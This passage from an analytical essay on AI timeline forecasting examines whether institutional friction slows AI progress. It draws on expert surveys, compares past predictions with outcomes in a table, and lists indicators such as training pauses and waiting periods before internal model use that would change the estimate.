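Suppose friction removes 10% today, so that *k* is 0.1 and *u* is 1.11. If better AI doubled *u*, the actual pace would rise 1.82-fold instead of doubling. The milestone 24 months away on the old trend would arrive in 13.2 months rather than 12, a delay of about five weeks. If progress stays on the old trend, friction adds no further delay, because the trend already includes the 10%.

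METR's finding for Anthropic shows that these strains did not prevent a large acceleration in 2026, although they could have made it smaller. Leicht also accepts that his argument will not persuade people who expect AI to accelerate its own development mainly through better software. The effect on chips is the easiest to check. If developers use a growing share of their compute for customers rather than research, as he expects, research compute will grow more slowly than total spending suggests.

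### Whether slower forecasts rest on friction

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

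These dates are decades later than those of the AI Futures Project, partly because the milestone is much harder. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. It must also be for sale, so a ban on releases could delay this milestone even if the developer was using the system itself.

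*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises why some respondents expected slow progress up to 2030, and few of their reasons concern research institutions. These respondents cited expensive compute, limited energy, a shortage of good training data and unreliable models. Many thought that current language models would not be enough and that researchers would need a new approach.

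One respondent predicted "unexpected barriers" when AI enters real jobs, which is mainly an argument about adoption. Regulation came up in a separate question about AI's effect on society. The summary of reasons for slow progress does not mention grants, peer review or company bureaucracy. A median of 2050 is therefore not evidence that experts expect institutional friction to delay AI for decades.

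In the same survey, Murphy and colleagues report 23% for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Respondents were estimating what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of 2030, which is different from the probability of rapid progress. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, and the institute corrected its wording.

### Earlier forecasts and outcomes

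If forecasters had underestimated friction, progress should often have been slower than they expected. On several benchmarks and measures, it was faster.

| Forecast | When made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | Gold-level score in July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath's three easier tiers by the end of 2030 | 2025 | 75% from the median expert | About 98% on the harder fourth tier in September 2026 |
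| Longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours from the median expert | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The Olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The 24-hour prediction comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and Ajeya Cotra had raised her forecast above that, but within two months she considered her forecast much too low. Even the lower limit of the 12-hour estimate, about five hours, matched the previous record.

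Some predictions about AI-assisted research were also too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was much higher.

Past arguments for slow progress also relied mainly on technical obstacles. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027 because models could not reason and invented facts, and because training data might run out. He cited a best score of 43% on the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning. By 2026, models scored about 98% on the first version of that test. His AGI forecast could still prove correct, but one of its main pieces of evidence was out of date in less than two years.

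Other forecasts were too fast. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI progress was moving at 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*. Naam found a larger shortfall in real work. Between June and October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted.

None of these forecasts isolated friction, so their errors cannot measure it. But adding months for friction would have made all four predictions in the table worse. Forecasters should therefore base any allowance for friction on a specific change they can name, not on a general feeling that institutions are slow.

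### Signs that should change the estimate

The thresholds below are judgments based on the estimates in earlier sections. They are far enough from the late-2026 values that ordinary variation should not often cross them.

| What to check | Late 2026 | Threshold | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the best score on Epoch's index over 12 months | About 14 points on trend | Below 8 or above 20 | Re-estimate the baseline before adjusting for friction |
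| Days of large training pauses at OpenAI | 25 in about 19 weeks | More than 35 in the next six months | Lower the rate by about 5% |
| | | None in the next six months | Treat the 2026 pauses as one-time delays |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Planned for January | Not started by the end of March | Add up to two months |
| Wait before a developer may use a powerful new model internally | 14 days at Anthropic | Congress requires 60 to 90 days | Lower the rate by 5 to 8% |
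| Time for a rival to match a record score | Two months on average | More than six months | Count the leader's delays of up to six months in full |
| Gap between open-weight models and the frontier | About four months | More than eight months | Check for greater secrecy, and lower the rate by up to 4% |
| Successful 4-to-8-hour tasks at OpenAI that needed human help | Over half | Less than a quarter | Consider a higher rate, because people are holding up less of the work |

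The limits in the first row follow from the standard error of about 2 points in each of Epoch's scores. The difference between two scores therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a range of two standard errors either side of 14 points runs from roughly 8 to 20. The 8% slowdown in the worked example is far too small to detect in these scores, so forecasters will usually learn about new friction from announcements and laws before they can see it in the scores.

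Forecasters may soon have a better way to observe unreleased models. In November, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed using it to track the pace of development. If several companies published it regularly, outsiders could see, months before the next model came out, whether a pause had slowed pretraining. They would learn much less about pauses in reinforcement learning.

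Other evidence would change the baseline instead of the friction estimate. A reply in the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggests watching for a time-horizon trend that is clearly faster than exponential, for better studies of coding uplift, and for AI coding revenue that approaches the combined income of all software engineers. A forecaster who sees any of these should recalculate *T*, then apply the same changes in friction to the new date.
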